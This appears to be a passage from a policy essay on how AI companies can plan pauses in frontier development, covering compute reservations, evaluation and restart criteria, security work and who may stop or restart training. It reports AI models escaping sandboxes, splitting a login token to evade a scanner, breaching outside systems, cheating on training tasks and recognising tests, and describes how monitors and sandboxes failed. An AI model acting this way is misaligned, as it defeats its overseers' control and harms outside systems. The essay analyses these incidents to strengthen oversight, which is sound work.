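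OpenAI disputes part of this account. It has since denied promising the computing power to that team, and described the pledge as at least 20% of the computing resources it "had secured", for AI safety. If a company's computing power grows fivefold, 20% of the original amount is only 4% of the new total. A promise spread over four years also doesn't entitle anyone to particular chips in a particular month.

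The reports rely largely on unnamed sources, but even by OpenAI's own account, the pledge would have been little use in a sudden pause. A reservation needs to specify how many chips are set aside, from which date and for whom, and the project leads need to be able to use them without asking again. The safest way to test whether the reservation works is to let them use it before the pause, when a refusal would do less harm.

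A pause in pretraining should make it easier to get chips for safety research, because the delayed run leaves some free. But other teams will want those chips for smaller experiments or for serving customers, and they will have projects ready. If the company agrees beforehand to give safety work priority, the leads of safety projects won't have to argue for the chips during the pause.

### Whether any agenda fits into months

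Even a well-equipped agenda may be too small for the problem. Amodei thinks the chance of an AI disaster depends on how carefully developers train their models, how well they can see inside them and whether they hold them back when something looks wrong. He rejects the comparison to a dice roll with fixed odds, and thinks the right choices can make the risk very small, though never zero. His aims for Anthropic's six-week delay are better security and alignment for the next model, and a company can at least make progress on both in that time.

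Lifland expects that working out how to align superintelligent AI will take many years. He doesn't believe researchers are within a year or two of knowing how to do it with high confidence, even with AI's help, and he calls companies' plans for using that help "nebulous". He also reads Amodei as implying that a slowdown within the United States might be enough, though he acknowledges Amodei doesn't say so outright.

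Part of the disagreement is about what the work has to achieve. A company might make its next model acceptably safe in a few months and still have no idea how to align a superintelligent one. Amodei's optimism would then be justified for the next model, but Lifland would still be right about later ones. The disagreement also depends on whether developers already know roughly what to do. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz says Amodei has to believe that operational excellence and moderate caution are enough, and complains that he asserts this without arguing for it. Mowshowitz does accept that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems in practice.

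The automated-researcher study supports Amodei's case where developers can already measure the failures. It does much less to address Lifland's worry about systems more capable than any that researchers can test now. Lifland has the stronger argument there, because a company can't schedule a scientific discovery for a particular week of a pause. His estimate of many years is still a judgement, and the work could take less time if AI became good at the fuzzier parts of alignment research.

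If he is right, a short pause can still help secure a longer one. Bowman and Hobbhahn both want researchers to turn evidence of danger into demonstrations that people outside the field can understand. A company could prepare the tools and the audience for this in advance, then use the first weeks of a pause to show officials what its model had done.

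## Evaluation tools and the conditions for restarting

A company needs tests that reproduce a model's behaviour so that it can show officials what the model has done. It also needs tests to decide whether to pause, check whether repairs are working, and justify restarting.

### What the tests have to do

Detecting a trigger for a pause and measuring progress during one require different tests. Staff looking for a trigger need to test every new version of a model within hours and miss as little as possible. They can tolerate a few false alarms because slower tests can follow. Researchers measuring progress during the pause need a test that takes few resources to run and gives a finely graded score, so that they can tell whether one repair worked better than the last.

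A restart needs tests that the repair teams haven't seen, like the hidden benchmarks for automated researchers. The company should also decide beforehand how many attempts count, because a model can pass by luck. Suppose an unrepaired model passes a noisy test 30% of the time. If staff can run the test five times and keep the best result, the chance of at least one pass is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%.

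### Coordinated pausing and its last step

Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing* (2023), worked out how test results could start and end a pause across the whole industry. They wrote it at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, and their scheme has five steps:

1. Developers or outside auditors test frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. When a model fails, its developer stops training and deploying it and similar models, restricts access to similar models already in use, and stops publishing related research.
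3. Other developers learn of the failure and pause their own work on similar models.
4. The developer contains the model, finds out why it failed, makes it safer and adds controls on its use.
5. Developers resume only when they reach a safety threshold.

Alaga and Schuett treat the thresholds for stopping and resuming as closely linked, but they suggest making the second harder to meet. To end a pause, a model might have to pass more demanding and more varied tests than the ones it failed at the start. This seems right, because if the two thresholds were the same, a model just over the danger line could score below it by luck on a retest, and the company would restart with much the same model.

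The last step requires tests for the capability in question, but in 2023 Alaga and Schuett knew of no dedicated evaluations for exploiting software flaws or developing weapons. The developer also has to understand why the model failed, but Alaga and Schuett thought interpretability research took too long to be practical during a pause. They did not specify the thresholds and expected whoever decides to need some discretion.

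Deciding who can end the pause is perhaps the hardest part. A developer whose model passed the evaluations will probably want to resume before the one whose model failed. A vote among developers might break antitrust law. Alaga and Schuett favour a mutual auditor, a single outside organisation that tests every participant's models and must give permission before anyone resumes. Developers might refuse to give one auditor so much power, since a pause could cost them billions of dollars.

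They also advise developers to decide in advance what else they will do with the idle computing power, and to avoid promising release dates. If a company has promised customers a model in March, its managers will find it hard to base the decision to restart on anything other than that date.

### What METR can still measure

In 2023, Alaga and Schuett thought ARC Evals, now called METR, was the only organisation that could act as the mutual auditor. METR's best-known measurement is the time horizon. People and models attempt the same tasks, and METR estimates how long people take to complete the tasks that a model fails half the time.

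That estimate needs plenty of tasks that the model finds hard, and METR has been running out of them. Only 5 of the 228 tasks in the suite it was using in mid-2026 take a person 16 hours or more, and METR calls figures above 16 hours unreliable. In June it gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol a time horizon of 11.3 hours, 71 hours, or more than 270 hours, depending on how it counted the runs in which the model cheated. If a company had promised to pause at 40 hours, roughly a working week, the same test runs could have put GPT-5.6 Sol well below the threshold or far above it.

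METR updated its measurements on 20 November. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) write in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. In one of these tasks, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful. That is another reason to leave the design of new tests to people during a pause.

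The figures could also be too high. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that benchmarks favour tidy tasks that a program can mark right or wrong. He cites OpenAI's data on its internal work, where the length of task that AI completes 80% of the time grew much more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted. If he is right, a trigger based on time horizons may stop a company earlier than necessary.

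Triggers written in words have a similar problem. METR estimates that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in speed, with a plausible range of about 1.3 to 3 times. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra, who thought this meant Anthropic had already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its safety framework. Someone who favored the lower end of the range could reasonably disagree. Outsiders can't easily settle the question, because the published version leaves out some of the findings that most influenced METR's conclusions about risk.

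### OpenAI's pauses in the summer of 2026

OpenAI's first pause that summer involved failures its tests had missed. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a model that could work alone for very long periods. During limited internal use, staff asked it to improve the training of a small language model and post the results only to the company's Slack. The model spent an hour finding a flaw in its sandbox (the sealed environment meant to contain it) and posted the results on a public website. In another case, it split a login token in two so that a security scanner wouldn't recognise it.

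OpenAI cut off access to the model and turned these incidents into new tests. It also trained the model to remember instructions during long tasks and built a monitor that checks whole sequences of actions, since each step may look harmless by itself. To justify restoring limited access, staff replayed situations in which the model had misbehaved, with the safeguards running. The safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be minor.

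A replay is quick to build and directly addresses what went wrong. But it covers only failures that someone noticed, and OpenAI acknowledges that a replayed model may not try the same thing again.

The break-in at Hugging Face in July led to a much broader pause. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, and its September follow-up describe which work stopped and how it resumed.

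| Work | How long it stopped | How it resumed |
|---|---|---|
| Running frontier models in research clusters with code execution or tools that could reach the internet | Varied | Staff reviewed each workload separately and changed some before allowing them to run |
| RL training of the latest models intended for release | Two weeks | At a smaller scale, under stricter controls |
| The largest planned frontier RL run | Until 28 August | After OpenAI put new safety and security requirements in place |
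| Some smaller experimental training runs | Still on hold on 1 September | |

Other research and work on customer products continued, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

OpenAI was also cautious because it suspected that its next model, Astra, might reach the Critical level for cybersecurity in its safety framework. Broadly, a model at that level can find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without human help. Confirming this took time. Astra scored 100% on a standard test of writing exploits, but OpenAI worried that the model had seen some of the answers in training. Staff therefore built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws, and experts watched Astra attack a hardened browser and operating system.

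OpenAI raised the possibility on 7 August and tightened its controls on suspicion, before confirming it on 1 September. Waiting for confirmation would have meant a delay of 25 days, more than half the length of Anthropic's six-week pause. A company can also act on suspicion if it writes "cannot rule out" into its trigger.

The grounds for restarting were less clear. In August, OpenAI said it would use smaller training runs and evaluations to check its safeguards and gather more evidence of alignment before starting the largest run. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) then reported that the run had restarted once the new requirements were in place. Outsiders can tell from this that the company had done certain work, but not how safe the result had to be. *Path to Astra* gives no numerical threshold for the restart and names no outside reviewer who had to approve it.

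It does give test results for Astra, mainly to support the model's release. OpenAI took the hardest tasks from the evaluation that had led to the break-in and added "honeypots," tempting targets that a model could attack instead of doing its task. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, went after them in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* launch page reports 48% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0% for Astra on a test that also drew on the break-in. The two figures for GPT-5.6 Sol may come from different versions of the test.

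A score of zero is encouraging but limited evidence. Zero attempts in 100 tests, for example, would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%. On 9 September, OpenAI added a caution to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that a lack of observed failures does not establish that a model is reliable in other settings. The revised text also refers to findings that the model sometimes recognises when it is being tested.

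OpenAI's rules leave such decisions largely to the company. Under the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders accept or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees them. Within a month of the August restart, another internal model got around its safeguards and OpenAI paused training again. The cause may have been new, so this doesn't prove that the restart was premature. But without a published threshold, outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI missed its own standard or had set it too low.

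### Anthropic's summer halts

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a case in which the evaluations themselves were dangerous. Outside partners were testing how well Claude models could hack, with the models' cyber safeguards deliberately switched off. A configuration mistake left one partner's test environment connected to the internet, and the models gained access to real computer systems. Anthropic then halted external cyber evaluations of pre-release models and, briefly, its internal ones.

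During such a halt, the company can't fully measure the ability that it is worried about. It has to repair its testing setup before it can use tests to justify anything else. Alaga and Schuett foresaw part of this problem in 2023, when they compared some evaluations to gain-of-function research, in which scientists make a pathogen more dangerous in order to study it.

Before restarting its internal evaluations, Anthropic built a classifier (an automatic detector) that blocks an attempted escape before the action runs, ends the task and alerts a person. It also moved high-risk tests into stronger sandboxes. External evaluations resumed under a list of practices for partners, who should cut off internet access by default and check this before every evaluation. Partners should also have the model try to break out under close supervision before the real test, and confirm that each task has a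 legitimate solution, because models often look for forbidden routes when a task is impossible.

A company could do most of this before anything goes wrong. Anthropic says it had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment, and it began investigating only after OpenAI disclosed an incident of its own.

Before the summer pause in riskier RL environments, Anthropic had already frozen all changes to its RL training environments for about a month in April, because staff were producing new ones faster than its systems could vet them. It flagged more than 10% of the environments for problems such as broken tasks or rewards that a model could win by cheating. Each repaired environment had to pass a rebuilt review before returning to training.

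That restart rule is sensible, but flawed environments still stayed in training longer than they should have because some human reviewers dismissed the automatic monitor's warnings as false alarms. Anthropic suspects that such flaws contributed to the summer's incidents, and it is now tightening the conditions for dismissing a warning.

In a later assessment of the incidents, Anthropic admitted that its pre-release audits had not revealed misalignment this severe. It has since added tests for the same behaviour, including a hacking exercise with no permitted solution.

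Developers can check a restart test by running it on a model that researchers have deliberately made misaligned. If the test doesn't catch that model, passing it is only weak evidence that a model is safe. Anthropic trained such a model on 80 environments where cheating was possible, then placed it in simulations based partly on the summer's incidents. The model tried to break out of its simulated sandbox and attack other simulated systems. Several publicly available Claude models did not misbehave to the same degree.

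### Writing the criterion before the pause

A company that writes its restart criterion during a pause already knows roughly how its model scores, what each week of the pause costs, and which competitor is about to release something. Even honest people can then end up choosing a criterion that the model can meet. If the model still misbehaves in 2% of tests, a limit of 3% will seem reasonable to people who are eager to get back to work.

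Both companies had reasons to be eager, since they were reportedly preparing for trillion-dollar stock market listings (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*). Steven Adler told Nolan that the industry needs predictable and verifiable pacing, "not just ad hoc decisions to slow down." Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* reports that Andrew Freedman of the non-profit Fathom expects the length and rigour of such efforts to depend on market pressure and on how hard it is to verify alignment internally. In the same article, former OpenAI board member Helen Toner describes pacing as taking enough time to meet reasonable safety standards, whatever that takes. This is a good principle, but someone has to set those standards before companies can apply it.

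It is fair to object that nobody can write a test for a failure they haven't imagined. OpenAI's best tests came from incidents that its earlier evaluations had missed. But a company can settle most of the criterion without knowing what will go wrong, and then add scenarios based on the incident once the pause begins. Here is a sample for a pause that starts when a model breaks out of its sandbox:

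| Part of the criterion | Sample rule |
|---|---|
| Work it covers | RL training in which the model can run code or use tools that might reach the internet |
| Measurement | 300 runs on scenarios that the repair team has not seen, each with an opportunity to reach a forbidden system |
| Check on the test | A deliberately misaligned model must take the opportunity in at least 90% of runs |
| Threshold for the model | No attempts in the 300 runs |
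| Threshold for the monitor | It blocks at least 95% of a separate set of planted escape attempts |
| Retests | One, with new scenarios, and only after a documented change to the model or monitor |
| Reviewer | An outside evaluator, under a contract signed before the pause, runs the tests and must approve the restart |
| If the evidence is unclear | The work stays on hold |

The numbers are illustrative, but a test needs enough runs to detect rare escape attempts. A model that attempts to escape in 1% of runs would have about a 5% chance of getting through 300 runs without an attempt (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). A rate of 0.5% could easily go unnoticed. At that rate, a model would make about 5,000 attempts in a million training runs, and a monitor that blocks 95% of them would let 250 through. A company training at that scale should probably require a higher block rate, or rely on a sandbox that still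 contains the model when the monitor fails.

OpenAI's new monitoring rule rightly makes stopping the default. When the system raises a top-priority alert, staff are expected to stop the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. The sample applies the same principle to restarting, so people who want to continue have to produce the evidence. The company's leaders can extend the pause if they have doubts that the tests don't capture, but they can't shorten it.

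Anthropic has tried something similar with its own staff. In the spring it moved part of the company, including about 150 product engineers, to security and related work, and each team had to meet strict exit criteria before returning to its old job. Most had done so by early summer. This shows that a company can make teams meet conditions before they return, although Anthropic itself judged whether they had met them.

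### A tool built ahead of time

A well-written criterion is of little use if checking it takes longer than the pause. Anthropic has made the check much shorter for some safeguards. It had aimed to build, by 1 January 2027, an internal red-teaming system that attacks the company's own defences to find weaknesses. In October 2026, it announced in its Frontier Safety Roadmap that it had finished early.

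Between 20 April and 11 September, Anthropic ran bug bounties, which pay outsiders for finding flaws, on the classifiers that stop its models from helping with biological weapons. It then gave its automated system the same eight questions to try against three generations of classifiers, and compared the results with the best human submissions. The system did better in 23 of the 24 comparisons and tied in the other. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties took weeks to months.

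A company in a six-week pause could use such a tool after every round of repairs, but might not have time for even one full bug bounty. The company had also decided beforehand that the system would count as a success if its findings were more substantial overall than those from the bounties.

Anthropic designed and judged the comparison itself, and the comparison covers only one kind of safeguard. The task also suits automation, because an attack on a classifier either gets the forbidden help or doesn't. Testing a model for hidden goals this way would be much harder. Still, this tool would shorten a pause prompted by misuse risks, and Anthropic built it without knowing whether such a pause would happen.

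### Safety cases for training runs

No single threshold covers everything that could go wrong in a large training run. In September 2026, OpenAI proposed safety cases for training runs, in which a developer would have to argue that the run itself is safe, as well as the finished model. After a sandbox escape, the developer might argue that the model rarely tries to break out, that the monitor catches the attempts, and that the sandbox holds if the monitor fails. Each claim would need its own evidence, and a reviewer could ask what happens if one is wrong.

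Safety cases have long been used in industries where accidents can kill people, but *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes the debate about using them for frontier AI as "nascent". *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) already includes training among the activities that a developer should be able to defend as safe enough, but treats the methods for doing so as immature.

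*How to pace the US frontier*, by the AI Futures Project, describes a system in which independent assessors with an employee's access to each company would estimate the risk of its work over a coming period, and the government would set a maximum. The group likes this idea in principle but would not start with it. Its example uses an average of roughly 1% existential risk per company per month. If three companies each ran that risk, the total would reach about 40% after 17 months (1 − 0.99⁵¹). The group admits that this is enormously high, but in the same example it puts the risk of an AI takeover at 75% if development proceeds at full speed.

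Such a system would reward a company for using safer methods as well as for going slowly, and the group considers a well-run version ideal. It worries, however, that competent assessors may not exist and that companies will press them to find the risk acceptable. A badly run version could displace simpler rules that are harder to game, such as a cap on the share of computing power used to develop new models. The group therefore suggests starting with the simpler rules.

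*AI companies are unlikely to make high-assurance safety cases* raises a further doubt about whether companies would produce really convincing safety cases if powerful AI arrives soon. Its author notes that OpenAI's safety framework requires the company to reduce risks to a certain level but does not specifically commit it to producing such a case.

Writing a safety case for one training run is a smaller task than estimating a whole company's chance of causing a catastrophe. The developer can name the dangers, limit the period covered and test many of the claims, so OpenAI's proposal seems workable sooner than the AI Futures Project's full system. The objection about pressure applies to both proposals. If OpenAI writes the case and its leaders approve it, the decision will resemble the one it made in August, but with more documentation. An outside reviewer would help, as would a rule that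 keeps the run on hold until that reviewer accepts the case.

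## Security work that takes longer than a pause

Even strict review can't make a training run safe on insecure computers. The company has to prevent people from stealing the model and prevent the model from accessing systems without permission. Some of this work takes days, but other parts take longer than any pause a frontier developer has taken so far.

### Why security comes first

A pause stops a developer's own work but doesn't prevent others from stealing its model. Suppose a company is six months ahead of its nearest rival and pauses for six weeks to make its newest model safer. If the rival steals the weights at the end of the second week, the company loses its entire lead instead of the six weeks it planned to give up. The rival can then remove the safeguards and keep training the model during the remaining four weeks of the pause.

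The thief would still need engineers who could improve the model and enough chips to run it, so not every theft would be this damaging. But a government or a large rival would probably have both.

Poor containment can leave the company with no safe way to restart. OpenAI points out in *Securing our frontier model training environment* that models in development may not have finished their safety training. If such a model can get out of its training environment, restarting risks repeating the incident that caused the pause.

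Safety researchers need a secure environment too, because much of their work is running the model and studying what it does. In mid-August, weeks after the break-in at Hugging Face, many jobs involving Astra were still on hold until staff could move them to better-protected systems. OpenAI sensibly moved safety and alignment jobs first. A company that already had those systems could have kept its safety researchers working throughout.

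### Which attackers to prepare for

The best-known scale for this comes from RAND, an American research organisation. Its 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights* defines five security levels by the strongest attack that a system could probably withstand:

1. Attempts by amateurs
2. Opportunistic attacks by professional hackers
3. Attacks by cybercrime groups or by the company's own insiders
4. Standard operations by leading state hacking organisations
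5. Top-priority operations by the most capable states

RAND thought that defending model weights against the most capable states would take years of much heavier investment, which fits Karnofsky's worry in 2023 that good security could not be rushed. Among other measures, RAND recommended putting training and research on completely isolated networks.

In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of dated goals, Anthropic aims to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts" to steal its weights. But it accepts that the world's best-resourced attackers may target it at some point, and says it can't guarantee how well its defences will work against future attackers.

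A pause may mean that a company needs stronger security sooner. If it announces that it has paused because its new model is dangerously good at hacking, it also tells intelligence agencies that the model is worth stealing. The company can't then move from the third security level to the fifth in six weeks.

### What takes days, weeks or years

| Time needed | Example | Why it takes that long |
|---|---|---|
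| Days | Correct a faulty network setting and check that the fix works | A single team controls the setting and can test it straight away |
| Weeks | Move training and evaluation jobs into stronger sandboxes | Each job uses different tools and connections, so staff have to review and adapt them one at a time |
| A year or more | Move frontier research onto networks with no outside connection | The company has to change its buildings, equipment and software, and most of its researchers have to work differently |

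Extra engineers help more with the work that takes weeks than with a one-day repair, because they can divide the longer work between them.

Physical isolation is the clearest example of security work that takes longer than a pause. According to *OpenAI Cuts Off Frontier AI Models From Live Internet*, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune that cutting data centres off from the internet would mean stationing research teams at sites around the world. He also questioned whether the extra security would justify the cost. Even if it did, few researchers could move abroad within a six-week pause.

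Some small repairs are also slow, because somebody else controls the software. While testing its defences, OpenAI found a flaw in Brotli, a data compression tool that many web programs use. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that Brotli's developers had fixed the underlying error in their source code in February, before anyone knew it affected security. But they didn't release a new version at the time, so users kept running the flawed one. A company can often patch its own copy sooner if it knows which of its systems contain the tool, and it can list those systems before a pause.

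Investigations can also last longer than the pause that prompted them. OpenAI has been reviewing its models' past activity since July, and by late October it had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

### OpenAI's pause in September 2026

By September, OpenAI had replaced live internet access in frontier training with what it calls an "offline world", a stored copy of part of the web where models could still learn to browse, search and use applications. A research model then escaped it by exploiting a configuration error and reached another company's chatbot, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*.

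OpenAI's monitoring system flagged the breach within 15 minutes, and someone began reviewing the alert three minutes later, while the run was still going (Business Today, *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*).

Reports disagree about when the model got out. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* gives 2 September, but OpenAI's own statement of 23 October, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026), gives 20 September. In a longer post quoted by The Tribune, OpenAI says it restarted training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, which puts the start of the pause on 20 September. The fast alert makes it very unlikely that the model got out on 2 September and OpenAI waited 18 days to pause.

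The company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models and suspended their internal use. It then assigned teams of AI agents, running on the models it considered best at hacking, to look for ways out of its research systems.

OpenAI had kept a few connections open for routine purposes such as logging, and Business Standard quotes the company as saying that the agents found flaws "in almost every one of these services". Some of the flaws gave them limited internet access. The agents also escaped from virtual machines, which are meant to separate a program from the computer it runs on, and found ways to communicate with agents working on other tasks. OpenAI patched the software, tightened its network restrictions, and improved its monitoring and shutdown systems before it restarted RL training and internal use.

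AI labour probably explains some of this speed. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said the company's tools built around its cyber models had secured it "far beyond what we could have unassisted." In a pause, however, the best models for testing a company's defences may be the ones it has just stopped using. Deciding beforehand which models may run the tests, and where, would save time.

OpenAI reported that its agents found no route to the internet that they could "trivially exploit while concealing their activity from our monitors." Some of the agents did reach the live internet, so the safety of the restart depends partly on the monitors catching an escape and on people reacting in time.

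There is some evidence that OpenAI's new safeguards would give people time to respond. When OpenAI replayed the recorded activity from the Hugging Face incident with the safeguards running, the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox. In the original incident, the agents breached Hugging Face more than 30 hours after leaving the sandbox. But a more capable model might need far less time to do damage, and in September up to 18 minutes passed before a person looked at the alert.

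*Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes a review in which METR and Redwood Research found several new weaknesses in the monitoring system as it stood on 21 July. OpenAI said it had since patched all those affecting its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified this, according to The Straits Times. OpenAI made its September repairs later still, so the public evidence for them comes from the company itself.

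OpenAI was still working out its own standard for restarting three days before training resumed. Its proposal, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published that day (28 September), described full safety cases as a goal the company was still working towards. OpenAI has since made large-scale testing by AI agents part of the safety cases it uses to decide whether training can go ahead.

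The ban on live internet access has no published end point either. OpenAI says it will keep the ban until better safeguards justify wider access, but Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* notes that the company did not describe those safeguards. The ban was still in force on 18 November, when OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026).

### Why 11 days was enough

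OpenAI had been rebuilding its research systems since July, so the September pause does not show that a company can do serious security work at short notice. By 18 August, 33 days before the pause, OpenAI had already added controls to isolate riskier jobs from the internet, designed so that a single compromised job or service would not be enough to let a model out. The September incident suggests that this work was incomplete, but much of it was in place.

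OpenAI had already built the offline world too. ETV Bharat dates the internet-free method from 1 October, but the model escaped from the offline world in September. The monitoring system that raised the alarm also existed before the pause. Building one quickly would take computing power as well as engineers. In August, OpenAI estimated that monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the model activity it checked.

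In those 11 days, OpenAI tested and repaired a system that it had already largely built. The pause is good evidence that a company can find and fix many flaws quickly under those conditions, but it is very limited evidence about a company that would first have to build the offline world, the sandboxes and the monitors.

It is even weaker evidence about theft, because OpenAI's agents were mainly testing whether models could get out. The two kinds of security overlap, since keeping a model off the internet during training removes some routes by which its weights could leave. But a spy on the staff wouldn't need the model's help to copy them.

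### Anthropic's isolated-network project

Anthropic has been looking into a much larger change. Its *Previous goals*, an archive of completed or replaced roadmap goals, shows how the schedule moved.

In February 2026, Anthropic set a goal of launching ambitious security projects by 1 April. One of the two it chose was to prototype its main work on a very small scale under extreme security, with isolated networks, a few limited remote connections and strong physical controls. On 2 April it promised to finish the first phase by 15 May. That phase was an inventory of the components needed and a preliminary analysis of costs and timelines.

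The original schedule therefore allowed 43 days for the first phase. A company that began this project on the first day of a six-week pause would end the pause with little more than a list and an estimate, even if everything went to plan.

On 5 May, Anthropic moved the deadline to 30 September so that it could use the same resources for a broader effort to harden its systems, which it expected to do more for safety. It also said that, after initial discussions, it doubted isolated networks were feasible within the next one to two years, and that powerful AI might arrive in that time. This was an early view, and the company hoped the first phase would give it a firmer one.

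On 19 October, Anthropic reported that it had "broadly achieved the substantive components" of the goal. It had examined the systems that would take longest to change and had run real jobs in prototype environments to see how much productivity it would lose. It had also listed the necessary controls and begun putting those controls into production. It had prioritized other work over the physical controls. It planned to run some models in isolated environments soon, but did not say whether the prototypes had changed Anthropic's view on company-wide isolated networks.

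The second project had gone more smoothly. Anthropic built a prototype that checks whether an output came from a particular set of weights. This should make it harder for an intruder to tamper with a model unnoticed, but it wouldn't prevent anyone from stealing the model.

As part of its broader hardening effort, Anthropic aims to complete "a strong majority" of its planned security improvements by 1 July 2027, to protect both its weights and its training. It reasons that security depends on the weakest link, so staff have to get many small things right. In October it added physical security at data centres to the goal, because it is building more of its own. The company redacts parts of the public roadmap, partly to avoid helping attackers, which makes it hard for outsiders to judge its progress.

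This security work was already under way in May 2026, so Anthropic has allowed at least 60 weeks for it, ten times the length of a six-week pause.

The deadline may also be late by Anthropic's own estimate. Anthropic thinks it plausible that, as soon as early 2027, its AI could fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of top research teams in fields that matter for international security. It expects to have achieved most of its roadmap goals by then, but the hardening goal is not among the several it names.

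By 1 January 2027, it aims to keep central records of all its critical AI development and have AI search them for suspicious behaviour by staff or models. Investigators would need records like these in the first days of almost any pause.

### What a pause can speed up

A more favourable reading is that companies get security work done when they pause, rather than when they make plans. Anthropic had a written goal with a date, but moved the resources elsewhere within five weeks. OpenAI made its biggest changes after its agents broke into another company, and accepted what it called "great cost and delays to frontier research". While training is paused, engineers and chips are free for other work, and the research teams have a strong reason to help the security team finish.

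I think there is a lot of truth in this.

The effects can also outlast the pause. OpenAI has reserved substantial computing power for continuous testing by its agents, and that testing was still going on in November.

But the break-in probably created as much of the urgency as the pause did, since OpenAI kept rebuilding its systems after RL training resumed in August. Anthropic's change of plan in May moved resources to security work that it considered more valuable, so it wasn't simply neglect. Urgency also does much more to speed up work held up by a lack of people, chips or permission than work that depends on a new building or on researchers learning a different way of working.

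A company gets the most from that urgency if it has done the slow work beforehand. If it has already finished an inventory of controls like Anthropic's, its engineers could start installing them on the first day of a pause instead of spending the first weeks working out which ones it needs.

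## Authority, staff roles and money

Engineers can start installing controls on the first day of a pause only if somebody has the authority to take them off their old projects. The company also has to know which work may continue and how it will pay its bills while its next model is delayed.

One contributor to an online forum has asked Anthropic to settle these questions in a "comprehensive plan to Pause", much of it public. The plan would have an institutional part (who decides, and on what basis), an operational part (what happens next) and a business part (where the money comes from). It would cover an extended halt to frontier work, well beyond anything OpenAI or Anthropic did in 2026. The contributor argues that a rule for when to pause would not be enough, because the evidence will probably be ambiguous when the time comes, and rivals and investors will be pressing the company to carry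 on.

### Who may stop what

A false alarm that ends a single task wastes a few minutes of computing, so a company can safely let software make that decision. A false alarm that halts pretraining may leave a huge cluster idle for days. It makes sense to let junior staff order small stops and to leave the large ones to senior people. Here is one way to divide the authority:

| Work | Who may stop it | Evidence needed | Who must agree to a restart |
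|---|---|---|---|
| One task | Monitoring software | An action that looks like an attempted escape | The engineer on duty |
| One training run | The engineer on duty | An alert that nobody can explain within 30 minutes | The run's lead and a security lead |
| All RL training that uses code or outside tools | The head of safety or the head of security, acting alone | A confirmed escape | Both heads and an outside reviewer |
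| Pretraining, or the release of a new model | The chief executive or the board | Tests cannot rule out a dangerous capability | The board and an outside reviewer |

When a pause covers more than a single task, either one person or the board can stop the work, but restarting it always takes at least two parties.

Anthropic and OpenAI have automated some of the smaller stops. Anthropic's escape detector ends the task, and Nolan reports that OpenAI's new tools trigger a pause if nobody resolves an alert within 30 minutes. Stops that depend on people are less reliable. Anthropic's reviewers dismissed genuine warnings about flawed training environments as false alarms, and an engineer who fears blame for halting an expensive run may also dismiss a genuine warning. The plan should state that a mistaken stop made in good faith won't count against anyone. It should also name deputies in case the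 head of security can't be reached.

The rules are often vaguest at the top of the company. For example, Amodei's promise to stop if Anthropic ever decides that AI can't be built safely doesn't specify a test or who would apply it. In practice the founders would probably decide. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, which draws on the company's prospectus, a single "Class F" share carries 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters, however many other shares the company issues, and the founders jointly decide how to vote it. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose shares carry no right to profits, elects most of the board, but the founders can overrule the Trust if employees side with them.

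Ordinary shareholders can't outvote the founders to end a pause, but it would also be hard for anyone to make the founders begin one. thezvi regards the Trust as a good governance body but not an AI safety body. A published plan would give trustees and employees something specific to hold the founders to.

A pause could also be too hard to end. In *Misaligned Incentives in Pause Scenarios*, a contributor to Anima Labs known as antra argues that politics would make it virtually impossible to lift a pause once it was in place. That worry applies mainly to government-imposed pauses. A company that stops alone loses ground to its rivals every week, so most of the pressure on it is to restart early. Still, an outside reviewer who never answers could hold up a restart indefinitely, so the contract might require a decision, with reasons, within ten working days of receiving the evidence.

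### Work that may continue

A stop order also needs a list of exemptions. Security repairs, monitoring and support for existing customers should continue, as should the safety research that the pause is meant to allow. If the company works out this list during the pause, cautious managers may halt useful projects, and ambitious ones may find reasons to continue theirs.

Some work is hard to classify as either safety or capabilities research. Suppose a researcher fixes RL tasks that a model could pass by cheating. The repair discourages cheating, but it also means the next model has to learn the skill each task was supposed to teach, so that model will probably be more capable. Calling the project safety research doesn't remove that effect, and banning the project would stop one of the repairs that the pause is for.

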